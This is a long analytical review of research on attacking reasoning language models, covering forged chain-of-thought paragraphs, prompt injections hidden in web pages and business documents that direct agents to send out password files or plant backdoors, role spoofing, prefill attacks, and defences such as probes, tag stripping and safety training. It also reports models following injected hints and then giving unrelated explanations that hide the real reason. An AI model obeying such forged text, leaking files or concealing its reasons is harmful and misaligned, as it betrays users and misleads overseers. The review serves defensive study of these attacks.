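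Ye and colleagues tested the attack on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set. The six OpenAI models they tested complied with 0–4% of the bare requests, and OpenAI reports similarly low figures for standard jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Adding the forged paragraph raised the success rate to more than 80% on o4-mini and both open-weight gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. The success rates on models from three Chinese developers were 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

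These forgeries are justifications, which had failed on o1. The results may differ because o1 displayed only a summary of its reasoning, so Kuo and colleagues copied the summary's style, whereas CoT Forgery imitates the raw text. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why execution steps in the summary style worked so well. Settling the question would require testing both kinds of forgery on the same model.

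In the second experiment, the attack came from a web page that an innocent user asked an agent to summarise. The agent could run commands on a computer that held a file of passwords and keys. Ye and colleagues hid a command in each of 100 Wikipedia pages, telling the agent to send this file to an outside server. Hiding commands in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. The command alone worked in 0–2% of runs, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. When a paragraph of forged reasoning followed the command, the agents tried to send the file in 56–70% of runs.

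That comparison keeps the command and the page constant, but the forged paragraph adds both an argument for obeying and the style of the model's own reasoning. The chat experiments separated these two factors.

### Style or argument

Ye and colleagues first weakened the arguments by having the second model justify each request with a plainly irrelevant fact, such as what the user was wearing or the time of day. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument doesn't explain their success.

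Ye and colleagues then had the second model rewrite each forged paragraph in ordinary language, with instructions to preserve the content, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The request, the invented policy, the place in the message, the tags and the number of attempts all stayed the same, so the original forgeries did not do better because they accompanied easier requests. The wording was therefore the cause, provided the rewriting preserved the argument.

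There are two reasons to think it did so well enough. If absurd arguments work about as well as plausible ones, slightly garbling an argument shouldn't lower success by 51 points. Much smaller edits also had an effect. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing a two-word phrase that is common in the model's reasoning lowered success from 61% to 42%. Turning the clipped sentences into standard prose lowered it to 26%, while changing "we" and "us" to other pronouns lowered it only to 58%. The 61% starting point is odd, since the same model exceeded 80% in the main experiment and 61% is the average for all six models. The order of the effects is probably more reliable than their exact sizes.

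This is the matched control that the experiments on bird classifiers lacked. The attack scores 51 points higher than the control, and the plain-language version, at 10%, does only slightly better than the bare request. So most of the attack's effect comes from sounding like the reasoning trace.

The attacker needs to know what the model's reasoning sounds like but doesn't need to understand it, and a nonsensical line of thought works about as well as a sensible one. A model that reasoned in a shorthand nobody could understand might be just as exposed if an attacker could obtain samples and type something similar. The attack requires reasoning and messages to both be text, and being able to understand the trace mostly makes it easier to imitate.

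### What a role probe measures

Ye and colleagues also looked for internal signs that the models mistake forged reasoning for real reasoning. In ordinary conversations, real reasoning has both reasoning tags and a reasoning style, so if a probe were trained on activations from those conversations, nobody could tell which of the two it had learned to detect.

Their role probes get round this with text that has no particular role. They took passages from the web and wrapped each one in all five role tags in turn. A linear classifier then learned to predict the tag from the activation $h_t$ at each token $t$. Since the same words appeared under every tag, the words couldn't help it. The probe's output for reasoning is

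$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

or the probability it assigns to the token being part of the model's own chain of thought. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the equivalent scores for user messages and tool text.

The probe was not trained on conversations, but it worked on one. In a chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and the user's messages 3%. Ye and colleagues then removed all the tags, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85%. Although the probe had learned only from tags, it was responding to the style of the text, even when the tags contradicted that style.

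The same thing happened with user messages on four open-weight models. Text in a typical user's style scored between 76% and 88% Userness inside tool tags. If the tags determined the score, it would be near zero.

Very small cues can shift these scores. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning begins immediately after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it, which makes it a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. Only the version without the space raises CoTness by itself.

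In the harmful requests, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded forgeries. Across all 626 attempts, the lowest-scoring succeeded 9% of the time and the highest-scoring 90%. But half of these attempts used the reworded versions, which scored low and mostly failed, so much of that rise may just repeat the result of the rewording test.

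The evidence from agents is better on this point. Ye and colleagues placed the same command inside 212 different framings, some of which stated that the next passage came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the command's success rate rose from 2% at the lowest Userness to 70% at the highest. The relationship held even among framings that claimed the same role.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify a speaker by how the text sounds, which they call role confusion. The probe results support this but can't prove it on their own, because they show only a correlation. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction while leaving the text unchanged would test more directly whether the internal signal causes the compliance. The probes also need open weights, so they can't be used on the GPT-5 models, which resisted the attack best.

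### An agent reads a poisoned document

Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, published in November, tried forged reasoning on agents with harder tasks. The user asks the agent to summarise a business document that contains hidden text. In one task, the text is meant to make the agent open a connection that lets an outsider control its machine and read secret files. In the other, it is meant to make the agent copy a software project, add a backdoor (here, a hidden way into the program) and upload the result. People reviewed every transcript and counted only attacks that the agent completed. Ye and colleagues counted attempts, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

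The researchers tested three versions of the hidden text. One gave the task as instructions, as a user might. The other two were reasoning traces, one from MiniMax-M2.5 and one from GLM-5.2, recorded while each model worked on the same task at the researchers' request. They ran each version with and without the tags that normally mark reasoning, and repeated each combination 50 times, for 1,200 runs in all. The table shows success with tags first, then without.

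| Voice of the hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5, remote control | MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | GLM-5.2, remote control | GLM-5.2, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42% / 8% | 50% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20% / 6% | 14% / 2% | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| A user | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Attacks written in the user's voice failed in all 400 runs. MiniMax-M2.5 was most vulnerable to its own reasoning placed inside tags. GLM-5.2 was much less vulnerable, and the backdoor attack succeeded against it in only one of 300 runs.

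The rows differ in content as well as voice, so voice may not explain all of the difference in their results. The user's version presented the task as a security exercise with numbered steps, which looks out of place in a business document. The traces contained a plan that a model had already worked out, in terms it was evidently able to act on. A model might follow its own plan more readily in any voice. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their limitations, though they come close to attributing the difference to voice alone when they write that voice, not instruction, determines success.

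The two traces provide a partial check, since both contain a worked-out plan. MiniMax-M2.5 followed the plan in its own trace more than twice as often as the plan in GLM's. This fits an effect of voice, but the plans may also have differed in quality. Rewriting MiniMax's trace in plain language with the same steps, as Ye and colleagues did with their forgeries, would separate the two explanations. Until then, the gap of 42 or 50 points is an upper estimate of the voice's effect.

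The study shows convincingly that forged traces are hard for the user to notice. When the hidden text was written as MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning and placed in tags, the model's final answer didn't mention it in about 70% of runs, compared with 2% when the text was written in the user's voice. These figures include runs in which the attack failed, so a user often got no warning even when the agent hadn't obeyed.

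### Long reasoning without a forgery

Attackers can also exploit a model's reasoning without imitating it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a long, difficult puzzle before a harmful request. The model reasons about the puzzle at length, sometimes for more than five minutes, and then answers the request. The model produces all of this reasoning itself, and most of it is harmless.

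On 100 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues also ran H-CoT on these models and got 60%, 65%, 66% and 11%, respectively. In their own attack, a second model revised the puzzle after each failure, using the target's reply and the length of its reasoning, so its success rates can't be compared directly with CoT Forgery's, which come from single attempts.

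Their explanation is that a long stretch of harmless reasoning dilutes the signal that makes the model refuse. They measure this signal as

$$R = h \cdot r$$

with $h$ standing for the activation at the prompt's final token and $r$ for the refusal direction, a direction of length one that largely governs whether the model refuses. In Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, $R$ fell for harmful requests as the puzzle reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, and hardly changed for harmless ones. The model also paid less attention to the harmful words relative to the words of the puzzle. Zhao and colleagues then disabled six of the attention heads (the parts of the network that decide which earlier words to use) in which this shift was strongest. That weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did.

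The length of the reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the attack's success. The full attack also restates parts of the harmful request in the puzzle's terms, which may disguise it. When Zhao and colleagues varied GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at the minimal setting, 76% at low and 68% at high, so more effort didn't make the model more vulnerable. The best evidence that length matters comes from their smaller test on the open model s1-32B, which complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning short, 51% at its natural length and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

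The attack requires only the model's reply and a count of its reasoning steps, so it would work just as well if the reasoning were gibberish. Reasoning can therefore make a model easier to attack even when no one can understand that reasoning.

### Newer models and fake markers

The GPT-5 models were the newest closed models that Ye and colleagues attacked. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) tests later models, but with forged user messages instead of forged reasoning. The attacker controls text that a tool returns, such as an email that the agent reads, and makes part of it look like a new message from the user. The forgery copies both a user's style and the markers that separate messages. Software normally prevents outsiders from inserting the real markers, so the attacker uses ordinary text that resembles them.

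In a set of simple office tasks, agents carried out the forged request more than 95% of the time on every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, Edelman and colleagues also had the real user make the same malicious request, a control that deserves wider use. Claude Opus 5 obeyed the forgery about as often as the user it impersonated (29.7% versus 28.6% of the time).

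Their tests let the attacker insert any characters into the tool's output, which is a generous assumption. AgentDojo's default formatting alters some characters, and under it the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. The attack worked on Claude again when the tool used JSON, another common format.

Edelman and colleagues also tested style and tags separately, by asking models whether a given passage had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever misjudged a passage because of misleading style, but often did because of fake tags. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over style. Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs tags, based on four open-weight models, therefore doesn't hold for every newer model. These results also make MiniMax-M2.5's strong response to tags less surprising.

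A model can fail to learn a rule as simple as "check the real marker" because the real markers, the layout and the style all agree in normal training data, so it can get the right answer from any of them. Edelman and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which a single number sets how much weight it gives fake markers. If the training data contains no fake markers, every value of that number produces the same output, so training does not push it toward zero.

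### Defences

The simplest defence is to strip reasoning tags from anything that comes from outside. Illendula and colleagues call this unreliable, which seems a little harsh, since in their own tests removing the tags cut attack success on MiniMax-M2.5 by about four-fifths on both tasks. Their other experiment, which used short messages to try to get a chatbot to reveal customer records, supports their view better. Removing the tags reduced leaks from 13.4% to 3.8% on GLM-5.3-Flash, but only from 13.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3.8-27B, and made no clear difference on a third model. Stripping tags also does nothing against CoT Forgery, which works through style and has no tags to remove.

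They add that stripping tags can move leaks into the reasoning trace, where a filter on the final answer would miss them. Their percentages support this for only one of the two models they cite. On Qwen3.8-27B, the number of runs that leaked only in the trace rose from about 18 to 33 out of 1,000 without the tags. On GLM-5.3-Flash, it fell from about 19 to 11, and these runs became a larger share of all leaks only because other leaks fell faster. Some runs on both models leaked only in the trace with or without tags, so a filter for private data ought to scan the trace too.

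Warning the model seems to help very little. The CoT Forgery team added a system prompt warning models about spoofed reasoning and tried the attack on another set of harmful requests. The success rate stayed at 96% on gpt-oss-20b and fell from 97% to 92% on gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% on o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but followed the forgery anyway, as one would expect if they didn't recognize the forged paragraph as part of the user's message.

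Training works better, but its protection is narrow. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, and it then handled new examples of the same kind very well. Its accuracy against fake markers reached 36% at best. Training it on fake markers gave no protection against misleading style. Ye and colleagues worry that if a model learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, and can't tell whose reasoning it is, it may come to distrust its own. They argue for this without measuring it, but it is plausible, and it would make the trace less useful to the model and a worse guide to its answers.

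A more promising defence uses the fact that the provider always knows where each piece of text came from. Edelman and colleagues built an improved role probe that scores each token in a tool's output, and raised an alarm when the activations looked like those for a user's message. They trained it on conversations filled with random words, with no attacks, and it still separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly. It also beat probes trained on examples of attacks. This readable signal inside the model helps the defender, but only someone with access to the activations can run the probe, and it can't catch an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone. Forged reasoning on a web page should trigger a similar alarm, but their tests used forged user messages.

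Hiding a model's reasoning trace makes its style harder to get, but an attacker needs only a few samples and has several ways to find them. Kuo and colleagues used o1's reasoning to attack o3-mini. For models that hide their raw reasoning, Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that made some of it appear in the visible reply. They found the style similar enough across several model families to reuse one set of samples for most targets. *EchoCoT* (2026) describes an attack that gets models to replay their hidden reasoning. Removing that reasoning from the model's context after each tool call stopped the replay, but models need it to finish their tasks.

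Filtering by wording runs into the same difficulty when the target is an agent's memory. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, studied an attacker who can add to the notes an agent keeps between steps. A false note says that the agent has already done some safety check, so the agent skips it. A filter for suspicious phrases stopped every crude forgery, but when the notes were written in plainer English, GPT-4o skipped the check in all 300 trials with the filter on, compared with 295 without it. These notes didn't need to sound like reasoning, presumably because they were already in a place the agent trusted.

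In Rahman and Kim's solution, the agent's software keeps a separate log of the checks it has run, protected by a secret key. Regardless of how a message is worded, the agent can skip a check only if the log shows that it has already been run. No forgery got past this defense on any of the three models they tested. It works because "I have checked the source" is a claim about an event, which the software can look up. But an event log can't confirm or refute the claim in CoT Forgery's forged paragraphs that a policy permits the request.

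## Edits inside the model's own reasoning

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can write the opening of its reasoning trace directly and let the model continue from there, so they don't have to disguise a message as the model's reasoning. This is called prefilling. Some companies have offered a version of it for closed models. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, cite Anthropic's 2025 instructions for prefilling Claude's response, and Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, used a DeepSeek interface that accepted the first words of the model's reply. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because prefilling the reply isn't quite the same as prefilling the reasoning.

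The model continues from a prefill as it does from any earlier text in its trace, because the trace doesn't record who wrote it. A prefill sits inside the reasoning tags, unlike a CoT Forgery paragraph.

Peng and colleagues measured how much the opening of a model's reasoning affects the safety of its answer. They gave StrongREJECT's harmful requests to five models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights (1.5B to 32B). Each model continued from the first 200 words of reasoning written by either the least safe of the five (1.5B) or the safest (32B). The table shows the share of answers that were safe.

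| Model | No prefill | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 14% | 13% | 51% |
| 7B | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| 8B | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| 14B | 68% | 48% | 69% |
| 32B | 72% | 35% | 74% |

The last column shows a legitimate use of the same access. An operator who hosts a weak model can improve its behaviour without retraining it by starting its reasoning with a safer model's words or inserting a reminder partway through. But Qwen3-4B, a newer model that was already safe 95% of the time, dropped to 84% when it continued from the 32B model's opening. Borrowed reasoning seems to help only if it's better than what the model would have written.

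An attacker who can prefill a model's response doesn't have to write any reasoning. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefilled reasoning produced harmful answers to only 25% of requests on gpt-oss-120b, because the model usually went on to explain why the request was disallowed. Prefills that left the reasoning out succeeded at least 99% of the time. This is close to a matched comparison, since both attacks used the same access and only one included readable reasoning.

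### Hints that models follow and don't mention

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used prefilling to test whether a reasoning trace affects the answer. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, using 50 questions where one item (here, Einstein) nearly always appears in the answer. They then started the model's reasoning with a hint to leave that item out. A "plausible" hint gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason. They collected 100 answers per question for each model and condition, or 45,000 in total.

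The researchers also asked the models why the item was missing. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it gave the injected reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Item listed: no hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint | Reason disclosed: extreme | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
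| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Inserting text into a model's reasoning does change its answers a lot. But each hint is an instruction as well as a reason, and models also follow instructions placed elsewhere. Hao and colleagues tried one question on DeepSeek-R1 with the hint in the user's message, in the system prompt and in the reasoning, and the model left Abraham Lincoln out of its list of presidents all three times. In its reasoning, the model described the omission as the user's wish when the hint was in the user's message, and as its own choice when the hint was in the reasoning. This is only one question, but it gives no sign that a hint in the reasoning affects the answer more than a hint elsewhere. The effect of an inserted instruction also doesn't show how much a model's ordinary, unedited reasoning contributes to its answers.

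The models disclosed extreme hints about 8% of the time on average, and plausible ones about 40%. When they didn't disclose a hint, they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields. Hao and colleagues tested whether shouting or hatred in the extreme hints explained the low disclosure rate, first by toning down the wording and then by replacing the hatred with a wish to deceive people. Disclosure stayed below 20% on every model.

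The paper's method is to ask the follow-up question only when the item is missing, but the paper also reports 30,000 follow-ups, one for every injected hint. If the models did get the question every time, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to explain an omission it hadn't made in nearly half of the plausible-hint cases, and its 35% is too low. The extreme-hint figures would barely change.

The other problem is that the control doesn't test whether the models could look back at their reasoning. Hao and colleagues injected a true reason for leaving out an item that didn't belong, such as Newton, who lived in the wrong century. The models repeated that reason more than 95% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the low rates elsewhere are real. But a model that knows when Newton lived could give that answer without having seen the injected reason, so the control shows only that the judge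 recognises a disclosure. Some models clearly could look back, since one explanation described the injected passage in detail.

Hao and colleagues call the unrelated explanations concealment. In Qwen3-8B, activations shifted towards a direction associated with sycophancy just before such an explanation, and away from it before an honest one. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation in the smallest of the three models.

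In this experiment, the trace is a much better record than the model's own account. It contains the hint in plain words, so a reader can see why Einstein is missing, though not who inserted the hint. Someone who only asks the model usually won't learn the reason or who inserted it.

### Repairing a damaged step

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests edits made partway through a trace, which, unlike a hint at the very start, come after the model has already done some reasoning. The researchers let a model solve a problem correctly, cut its trace off at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, edited what was left and had the model finish. They used nine open-weight models and 600 maths problems that all nine could solve, plus smaller sets of science and logic problems, and sampled eight continuations for each edit.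 A model passed if at least five of the eight reached the right answer.

Six of the seven edits changed only the last step before the cut:

- adding a correct step written by another model
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical fact
- scrambling the step with random characters
- replacing it with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia
- replacing it with the opening of someone else's reasoning on another topic

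The seventh reworded the whole trace so far while keeping its content.

The models mostly recovered from the edits, in many cases almost perfectly. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model (1.5B parameters) did worst throughout. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps with their own reasoning in between.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". About 15% of sentences in an unedited trace express doubt. That share jumped just after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording instead halved the amount of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and got more answers wrong than after any other edit. So an attacker could weaken a model's self-correction without adding false statements.

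Apart from rewording, the type of edit made little difference to accuracy. A false fact did about as much harm as random characters in the same place, which are a useful matched control because they carry no meaning. Random characters may cause a wrong answer, but an attacker can't use them to choose which one, whereas Hao and colleagues' hints removed a particular item they had chosen. Readable text gives an attacker a simple way to choose the outcome, although nobody in these studies tested whether an optimised string of nonsense in the same place could also do this.

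Recovering from an edit can also make the reasoning trace much longer. Inserting an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 218–239% on average, depending on where it was inserted. Two models account for much of that increase, and the median model's trace grew by about 158%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote five times as much even after a correct step, so something other than the damage must be affecting it. An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to raise the cost of running the model.

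### Do larger models recover better?

The results above suggest that larger models recover better from edits to their reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found the reverse for one kind of edit. They started the trace with the first 10% of the reasoning for an unrelated question, then let the model continue. In the R1-based family, the smallest model (7B) scored 1.3 times as high as the largest (70B). Two other model families showed a similar pattern.

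The larger models understood the problem. When Yang and colleagues showed them the same text and asked whether it addressed the question, they were nearly always right. Yet in 28 of 30 failures, the 70B model continued with the wrong topic. It often checked its work, but only on the wrong question. Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

The two teams disagree less than it seems, because they tested different ranges of model size. Von Recum and colleagues' size effect comes largely from the 1.5B model, and they say the others performed similarly. Yang and colleagues didn't test that model (they used it to write wrong answers for another experiment) and started at 7B. Von Recum and colleagues found little trend between 7B and 32B, so there is little for Yang and colleagues' results to contradict.

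The models also had different material to return to after the edits. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, a model had usually written at least a tenth of a correct solution before the edit, on a problem it was known to be able to solve, so it could return to its own work after a strange paragraph. Yang and colleagues' models had only the question to return to. The foreign text in their tests was also a tenth of a whole trace, which can be much longer than one step.

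Von Recum and colleagues' results start to agree with Yang and colleagues' where the two set-ups are most alike. The closest edit, which inserts the opening of unrelated reasoning, was especially harmful to EXAONE-Deep-32B. This is one of the largest models von Recum and colleagues tested, and Yang and colleagues saw larger models in the same family do worse. Models also most needed help after this edit. Adding "Wait" after it, 10% of the way through a logic problem, raised the pass rate by 20.5 points, compared with about 3 or less for every other edit. In Peng and colleagues' table, the 32B model also lost 37 points when an unsafe opening came first, more than any smaller model.

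Larger models are good at repairing their own work but can be worse at abandoning an opening they didn't write. This pattern is fairly clear, though I can only guess at its cause.

Someone could test this on one model family, from 7B to 70B, by inserting the same unrelated text every time and varying how much of the model's own reasoning comes before it, starting from none.

Von Recum and colleagues call Yang and colleagues' set-up less realistic and closer to a prompt attack. That makes it more relevant to security, since an attacker who can write to the model's reasoning would choose the opening that works best. Yang and colleagues also inserted harmful requests into the reasoning while the model was answering a harmless question, and again the smallest model in each family resisted best. When the same attack came through the user's message, the larger R1-based models resisted better. A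 model's resistance to hostile messages is therefore weak evidence that it will resist hostile prefills.

### Training models to override bad reasoning

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses prefilling as training material. It works as follows:

1. For a harmful request, a model with weak safety training writes unsafe reasoning. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, an over-cautious model writes reasoning that leads to a refusal.
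2. The opening of that reasoning, up to 500 words in the main version, goes into the trace of the model in training. About half of the safety prompts get such a prefill, and the rest get none.
3. The model continues the trace and answers, several times for each prompt.
4. A reward $R_i$ scores each final answer and ignores the reasoning. Going along with the prefill leads to a harmful answer or a needless refusal, and so to a low reward.

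Training then compares each attempt with the others on the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The update makes attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. It applies only to the tokens after the prefill, so the model learns to recover from the bad opening without learning to write it.

The comparison below is for an 8B model. "Ordinary training" means reinforcement learning on the same prompts without prefills.

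| Test | Before | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| The same, with an unsafe prefill | 45% | 79% | 99% |
| The same, with the whole trace replaced | – | 70% | 98% |
| Safe answers to jailbreak prompts | 24% | 73% | 89% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 90% | 78% | 92% |
| Competition maths | 81% | 82% | 84% |

These are strong results. The gain on jailbreaks is the most surprising, because those tests involved no prefilling. A 14B model improved by similar amounts on prefills and jailbreaks. The prefills used in training need to be unsafe. When Peng and colleagues used safe ones, the model did worse than with no prefills, presumably because it could earn the reward by going along with them. Prefilling every safety prompt also worked less well than prefilling half, because the model got no practice at starting safely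 on its own.

When an attacker repeatedly told RECAP-trained models to start again and inserted the same unsafe reasoning, 97% of answers were still safe after three rounds. Unfamiliar attacks in the prompt worked more often, with 12–21% of answers harmful. The models were small (4B to 14B), and someone with the weights could still try to train the protection away. The training might also make legitimate edits less effective, because a model that has learned to override over-cautious reasoning could override a caution that its operator inserted on purpose.

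Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, get a similar effect by training a model on 1,000 written examples. In 800 of them, a stronger model takes safe reasoning about a harmful request and inserts a "temptation" to help, followed by a correction. The other 200 contain a needless hesitation about a harmless request, also followed by a correction. The trained model learns to reproduce the whole text, including the temptation, whereas RECAP never trains a model to produce the bad opening.

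Zhu and colleagues tested AdvChain training by prefilling models' reasoning with text that turned from refusal towards compliance. The training cut the attack success rate from 74.67% to 9.33% on a 7B model and from 30% to 8.67% on Qwen3-4B, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only one or two percentage points. But the test has 150 cases, and an older method that trains only on clean safety reasoning got Qwen3-4B down to 12.67%, just six more successful attacks than with AdvChain. The attack also resembles AdvChain's training data, since a stronger model made both by inserting a bad turn into safe reasoning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not cover every kind of error and that they tested only single exchanges.

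The evidence is much weaker in mathematics. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on problems whose solutions began with one wrong step, rewarding only correct final answers. This model and a version trained on clean problems both solved 41% of ordinary problems. On new problems with a wrong first step, the model trained on flawed solutions solved 24%, the one trained on clean problems 19%, and the original model 20%. With 100 test problems, each of these three scores has a standard error of about four points, so the five-point gain could easily be chance, as Amjith and colleagues acknowledge. They also read the drop from 20% to 19% as a sign that clean training makes models more fragile, but that is a difference of one problem.

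### Whether the trace still explains the answer

If a model learns to distrust what it finds in its trace, the trace might stop telling us how it reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a way to state the worry. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt $P$ affects the answer $A$ through the trace $C$:

$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

A reasoning trace is unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer without going through the trace. The trace is "necessary" if changing it changes the answer, which is the effect a defender against tampering wants to prevent.

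The two aims conflict when a model ignores a false step in its reasoning without comment. Both can be met if the model writes "wait, that's wrong" and works out the right answer. The false step then has no effect on the result, and the full trace, including the correction, still explains that result.

In RECAP's whole-trace test, the model has to answer straight after reasoning that favours the harmful request, so it can't add a correction. Even so, 98% of the 8B model's answers are safe. A person reading those traces would predict the wrong answer nearly every time. This is good behaviour under attack, but it shows that the model can give an answer its trace argues against. The main tests by Peng and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues don't measure whether this also happens more often when nobody has edited the trace.

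Small models trained on artificial problems provide some indirect evidence. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports that models trained on consistent chains of steps reasoned through the steps, but switched sharply to skipping a step once the training data contained enough errors. This is a reason for concern about training on flawed traces, but the comparison with RECAP and AdvChain is loose. RECAP rewards recovering from the error, and AdvChain writes out the full correction, so both give the model a chance to learn the repair instead of the shortcut.

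*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning steps by corrupting a step and scoring how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 97 on school maths problems, so its answers depended heavily on the steps, but it scored close to zero on a bracket-matching task. Gemma-2-9B scored −52 on a set of logic problems, meaning that a corrupted step made it more confident. Neither model had gone through RECAP or AdvChain, so a low score after that training wouldn't prove that the training caused it. Showing that would require running the same test before and after training, on each task, with traces the model wrote itself.

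Another useful question is whether the model notices the edit. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes detecting a prefill when asked from resisting it by drifting back to normal behaviour. RECAP rewards only resistance. A model that refuses to continue unsafe reasoning may be reacting to the harmful content without detecting that someone else wrote it. In that case, its operator gets a safe answer but no warning that someone tampered with the trace.

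## Hidden, encrypted and wordless reasoning

A company might hide its model's reasoning traces so that attackers can't copy and edit them, as Kuo and colleagues advised for safety reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now do this and show customers at most a summary. But the full trace still passes through the customer's system in encrypted form. In the summer of 2026, researchers decoded these traces and used them to slip instructions to a model. Others have built models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

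### Why customers store reasoning they can't read

The commercial reason for hiding the trace is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's output. Reasoning is better training material than answers alone because it contains the intermediate steps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers had only the answers and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.4 mini. They trained one model to guess the missing reasoning, then trained a small model on the guesses. The small model scored 76.0% on a maths test, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone. So a competitor can get some of the benefit of the reasoning even if the trace stays hidden.

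Developers also hide reasoning traces for safety. They train models to leave harmful information out of replies, but they are wary of training the trace this way because a model might learn to disguise its thinking. A trace can therefore contain harmful details that the reply omits. When Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal, its reply contained only advice for manufacturers, but its hidden reasoning listed the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

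The company sends the trace to the customer because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, and someone has to store that reasoning between requests. Programs reach these models through an API, an interface for software. Many APIs are stateless, meaning the provider keeps nothing and the customer's program sends the whole conversation again each time. This saves the provider storage. It also fits the promise in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

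The provider therefore encrypts the trace and returns it with the reply. Anthropic describes it as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's program passes back unchanged.

### What the seal covers

The providers haven't published their designs in detail. The cryptographer Matthew Green worked out the likely design from the format of the blocks and the errors that altered ones produced, as Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, explains. It appears to be a standard method called authenticated encryption, which one can write as

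$$(c, t) = \mathrm{Seal}_K(n, a, r)$$

Here $r$ is the reasoning trace, $K$ is the provider's secret key, $n$ is a nonce (a number meant to be used only once), and $a$ is a label that anyone can read, such as the model's name. The output is the encrypted text $c$ and a short tag $t$. The customer receives $n$, $a$, $c$ and $t$.

Encryption keeps the trace secret, since nobody can recover $r$ from $c$ without the key. Authentication lets the provider detect changes. When a block comes back, the provider checks $t$ against $n$, $a$ and $c$, and rejects the block if even one character has changed. Nobody can forge a new block that passes this check without the key.

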